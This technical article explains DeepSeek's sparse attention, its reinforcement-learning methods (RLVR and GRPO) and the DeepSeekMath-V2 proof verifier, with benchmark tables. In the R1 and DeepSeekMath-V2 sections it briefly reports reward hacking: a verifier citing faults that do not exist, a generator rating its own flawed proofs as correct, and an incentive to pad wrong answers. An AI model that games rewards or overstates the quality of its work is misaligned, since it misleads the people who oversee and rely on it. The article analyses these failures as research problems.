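| Setup | Speed at 128,000 tokens | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexer in 1/2 of layers | +13.7% | −0.2% | −2.7% | +0.8% |
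| Indexer in 1/4 of layers | +22.7% | −0.3% | −0.9% | −1.6% |
| Indexer in 1/8 of layers | +28.0% | −0.1% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| All indexers, one layer late | +25.1% | 0.0% | −2.1% | −0.4% |

The losses are small and don't grow steadily as the indexers become fewer, so some of the variation is probably noise from single runs. But with indexers in only 1/16 of its layers, GLM-5 lost 61% on RULER and found none of the numbers hidden in long texts. Retraining just the indexers reduced the RULER loss to 7.4% and let the model find all the numbers. These tests use a baseline that already has DSA, so they don't measure what V3.2 lost by giving up full attention.

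### DeepSeek V4 and V4.1-Flash

For V4, DeepSeek reduced the number of entries the indexer has to score. In one type of layer, Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), the model merges every four tokens into one cache entry and then applies DSA to the merged entries. The larger model, V4-Pro, selects 1,024 of them, and the smaller V4-Flash selects 512. In the other type, Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, CSA leaves 262,144 entries to score and HCA leaves 8,192 to attend to. The two types alternate through most of the model, and both also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since merging loses detail.

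DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The comparison somewhat favours V4, because DeepSeek offered V3.2 only for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and attention makes up less of the total computation at shorter lengths.

In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* (2026), Raschka regrets that the V4 report has no ablation study, in which developers remove one part at a time to see what it contributes. V4 also had better training data, a new optimizer and other changes to the architecture, so its good benchmark scores don't show that CSA and HCA preserve quality. In his explainer on the two mechanisms, he extends this caution to the efficiency figures. The caution applies less to those figures, because better data or a different optimizer can't make the cache smaller. However, the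 number format also affects cache size. V4 stores most of its cache as 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek says nearly halves the cache compared with 16-bit numbers.

Later in the year, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced a model that drops HCA and uses a new version of CSA. In this version, some layers reuse both the cache entries and the selections of earlier layers, much as IndexShare reuses selections. In the second half of the model, later indexers score only the candidates that an earlier indexer picked. DeepSeek trained the model with sparse attention from the start, rather than beginning with full attention as before. Apart from a fixed amount for the most recent tokens, its cache takes 890 bytes per token, compared with about 70,000 for V3. When the text grows from 4,000 tokens to one million, the computation for each new token rises by only about a quarter, so total computation is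 close to the linear growth that Raschka had attributed to V3.2.

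## From R1 to V3.2: reinforcement learning and proof checking

R1 has the same architecture as V3, so its better reasoning comes entirely from post-training and mostly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers to questions, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy. In a review quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy counted RLVR as a new major stage of training by the end of 2025.

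### R1's rewards

DeepSeek first applied the method directly to V3-Base, without showing it any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model received an accuracy reward for correct mathematical answers and programs that passed their tests, and a format reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

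R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, and the model increasingly stopped to recheck its work, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Liu, Chen and colleagues gave V3-Base 500 mathematics problems in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and found that it already rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

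R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for language consistency, measured as the share of words in the intended language.

Raschka lists these three rewards and contrasts R1's "purely verifier-based" training with the mixed rewards of V3.2. That description fits R1's training on reasoning tasks but not all of its training. In the last 400 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also used reward models (networks trained to score answers) to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. It kept this part short because the model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes (reward hacking).

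### GRPO with four answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that turns rewards into changes to the model. Suppose the model answers the egg question four times and gets 31, 36, 41 and 10. Only 31 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. R1's version of GRPO gives each answer i an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question for R1.

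The older algorithm PPO needs a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, so it takes less compute.

For each answer of |oᵢ| tokens, training tries to maximize:

(1 / |oᵢ|) Σₜ [ min(ρₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β KLₜ ]

Here ρ is the token's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the version that generated the answer. The clipping limits how much the model can gain by changing one token's probability. The KL term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

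### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checking of proofs

RLVR checks only the final answer, so it can reward faulty reasoning. A model asked for 3 × 12 − 5 could calculate 3 × 12 = 34 and then 34 − 5 = 31, and it would get the full reward because the two mistakes cancel out. RLVR also can't be used for proofs, which often have no final number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) addresses both problems by training a language model to grade proofs.

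The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The team then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. If the verifier used the right format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.

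The verifier could still earn full reward by grading a flawed proof correctly but citing faults that didn't exist. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's scores were also part of the training reward, some of this improvement may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, rather than better analyses.

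The proof generator had a different weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment part of its reward:

R = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × self-assessment

The self-assessment score depends on how close the generator's own grade is to the verifier's, and on the meta-verifier's rating of the generator's analysis. The table gives the highest possible reward for each of five cases.

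| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that can't fix a fault in its proof therefore does better to report it. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade, and the team used these harder proofs to train the verifier further. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human grading entirely.

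Raschka compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In both setups, each side pushes the other to improve. But adversarial networks have opposite training objectives, whereas DeepSeek's verifier learns to grade accurately and the generator learns to agree with it. Raschka also notes that the verifier and generator end up as one model, with the final generator checking its own proofs.

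DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs.

Raschka describes a refinement method in which the model revises its proof, for up to eight attempts in all, and notes that accuracy still seemed to be rising at the eighth. This was a separate experiment on problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, with the proofs graded by the team's own verifier. The competition results came from a much larger search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a new proof from every pair. This produced 512 new proofs per round and continued until one proof passed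 all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. A hard problem could take more than 8,000 proofs, so the medal-level scores are weak evidence of what the model can do in eight attempts.

### V3.2's rewards and changes to GRPO

For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used their answers as training examples for one general model. A final round of reinforcement learning covered reasoning, agent tasks (in which the model uses tools over many steps) and human preferences together, because training on them one after another can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

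The V3.2 report lists three rewards for reasoning and agent tasks: a rule-based check of the outcome, a length penalty, and a reward for language consistency. Raschka quotes this list, but his summary applies the length penalty only to agent tasks. For general tasks, another language model grades each answer against criteria written for that question.

DeepSeek also made several changes to GRPO, mostly to keep long training runs stable. It set the strength of the KL penalty separately for each domain and found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

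It also corrected how GRPO estimates the penalty. Suppose the model writes a token with a probability of 10% in the reference copy but only 0.1% in the current model. The old estimate pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 99, which is the ratio of the two probabilities minus one. With the correction, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio, about 4.6, if the model hasn't changed since it wrote the answer. This keeps rare tokens from dominating an update.

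Some answers are out of date by the time the model learns from them. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had changed 15 times before it trained on the last batch. In V3.2's training, DeepSeek ignores an answer if it has a negative advantage and the current model has become much less likely to write it. It keeps answers with a positive advantage no matter how old they are.

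The last two changes make training conditions match those under which the model wrote the answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, small differences between the generation and training software can send the same token to different experts. DeepSeek records which experts were used during generation and trains those. It has done this since V3-0324, so the change isn't new in V3.2.

DeepSeek also records which tokens the model was allowed to choose from during sampling and applies the same limit in training. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the limit excludes the third, the first token's probability rises to 67%. Without the limit in training, GRPO would compare 60% with 67% and treat the model as having changed when it hadn't.

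DeepSeek calls the expert routing crucial and says that dropping stale answers helped in some unstable runs, but it published no separate test of any of these changes. Raschka (2025) reports in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that bad updates no longer ruined his training runs after he adopted "some or multiple" changes from a longer list. He made several changes at once, so we can't tell which of them helped.

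### Did V3.2 keep the original normalization?

The formulas in the V3.2 report keep only one of GRPO's two original normalizations, although Raschka writes that V3.2 "keeps the original GRPO normalization" and repeated the point in his year-end review. GRPO originally divided each answer's contribution by its length and its advantage by the group's standard deviation. The V3.2 formulas still divide by length, but the advantage is now just the reward minus the group's average. In the egg example, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25 instead of 1.73 and −0.58.

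Leaving out the division by the standard deviation changes how much the model learns from each question. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. If 8 of 16 answers are right, dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one is right, it multiplies them by 4.1. Very easy and very hard questions therefore get extra weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that evenly split questions should get more weight instead, because they hold the most information. With large groups, the division also changes what the training maximizes, from p to 2 arcsin √p, a result summarized in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

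Dividing by length causes a different bias, which V3.2 still has. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.25 gets a penalty of 0.0025 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00025 if it has 1,000. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty by making wrong answers longer. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions in their version, Dr. GRPO, and found that wrong answers stopped growing. V3.2's length penalty may partly offset this bias, though DeepSeek doesn't discuss it.

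V3.2 therefore adopted one of Dr. GRPO's two changes, so it is further from the original algorithm than Raschka concludes. His mistake is understandable because DeepSeek still introduces the formula by describing the step as "normalizing" the reward.

### V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale

Raschka also says that V3.2 uses the self-verification and self-refinement methods of DeepSeekMath-V2. In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek mentions DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method in a paragraph about V3.2-Speciale, for which it also reduced the length penalty. Willison chose that paragraph as the best explanation of how Speciale differs from the standard V3.2. DeepSeek may have used the data and reward method for the standard V3.2 too, but it doesn't say so. It reports using the refinement loop only for Speciale's attempts at the IMO and its Chinese equivalent.

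DeepSeek claims that the standard V3.2 model roughly equals GPT-5, but claims rough equality with Gemini 3.0 Pro only for Speciale. Raschka's opening claim that V3.2 performs at the level of both therefore depends on which version is meant. The table gives DeepSeek's scores from late 2025, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 High | Gemini 3.0 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
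|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 94.6% (13k) | 95.0% (15k) | 93.1% (16k) | 96.0% (23k) |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 88.3% (16k) | 97.5% (16k) | 92.5% (19k) | 99.2% (27k) |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 76.0% (31k) | 83.3% (18k) | 78.3% (27k) | 84.5% (45k) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 84.5% (13k) | 90.7% (13k) | 83.3% (16k) | 88.7% (27k) |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 2537 (29k) | 2708 (22k) | 2386 (42k) | 2701 (77k) |
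| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.7% (8k) | 91.9% (8k) | 82.4% (7k) | 85.7% (16k) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 26.3% (15k) | 37.7% (15k) | 25.1% (21k) | 30.6% (35k) |

V3.2 beat GPT-5 on some mathematics tests and was slightly behind on most of the rest. It scored below Gemini on all 16 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reports both models' scores, including the agent benchmarks. Speciale beat Gemini in mathematics and nearly matched it on Codeforces, but was well behind on the science and knowledge tests. It also needed 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini, so DeepSeek penalized length more heavily in the standard model.

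Speciale also reached gold-medal level in four competitions, including the IMO, where it scored 35 out of 42, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where it would have placed tenth. As with DeepSeekMath-V2, these results took many attempts. For each IOI problem, DeepSeek generated 500 programs and removed those that were invalid or in which the model had given up. It then submitted 50, the limit under the rules, choosing those with the longest reasoning.

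### DeepSeek's explanation of the gains

Raschka concentrates on techniques, such as the changes to GRPO and the proof verifier, while DeepSeek gives more credit to scale. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training, and attributes V3.2's reasoning scores to the larger budget for reinforcement learning. By comparison, Raschka's year-end review puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's training run. DeepSeek says scores kept rising as it spent more, but it published no comparison of V3.2 at different budgets, so it is unknown how much the extra spending helped.

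The other part of DeepSeek's explanation is its training data for agents. Raschka says he doesn't cover the work on tool use. DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 tasks, most of which involved searching the web or fixing real software. The total includes 4,417 tasks from 1,827 artificial environments that an AI agent built. In one example, which is hard to solve but easy for a program to check, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel.

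To build an environment, the agent collects data, writes tools for using it, and creates a simple task with a solution and a checking program. It then makes the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 could solve at least once in 100 attempts, because the model can't learn through GRPO from a task it always fails.

These artificial tasks are the only part of V3.2's new training that DeepSeek tested separately. They were hard enough to be useful, as V3.2-Exp solved only 12% of a sample of 50 and GPT-5 solved 62%. DeepSeek then trained a version of V3.2 from before reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. It improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, whereas V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning for agents had covered only search and code, did not. This is better evidence than DeepSeek offers for any of the GRPO changes.

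The report also tests a change in how the model is used after training. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, V3.2's score rose from 51.4% to 67.6% when DeepSeek cleared the record of earlier tool calls each time the model was running out of space in its context window. GPT-5 scored 54.9%, so V3.2 leads on this test only with that technique.

### R2 and the training of V4

Raschka's guess that an R2 might follow was reasonable at the time, since DeepSeek had released Speciale, a dedicated reasoning model it called experimental, the day before his article. V4 instead extended the hybrid approach with three modes: no reasoning, substantial reasoning, and reasoning for as long as the model can. V3.2 had already shown that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. Switching it on raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, only from 72.1% to 73.1%, but raised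 the score on Tool-Decathlon, a test of tool use, from 25.6% to 35.2%.

DeepSeek still trains dedicated reasoning models, but uses them as teachers. As *DeepSeek-V4* explains, the company again trained specialists with GRPO, including separate ones for the different levels of reasoning. It then replaced V3.2's final round of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a single student model learns from more than ten specialists by minimizing:

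L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant teacher. This gives the student a target for every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't identify the step that was wrong. DeepSeek says this method largely avoids the loss of skill that mixed reinforcement learning often causes.

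For context on V3.2's scores, DeepSeek reports that V4's highest reasoning mode beat Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests. By then Google and OpenAI had newer models, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind them.

Raschka predicted more accurately in his year-end review that developers would extend RLVR beyond mathematics and code by having a second language model score the answers. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek trained V4 with written grading criteria, as it had V3.2, but this time the model graded its own answers.
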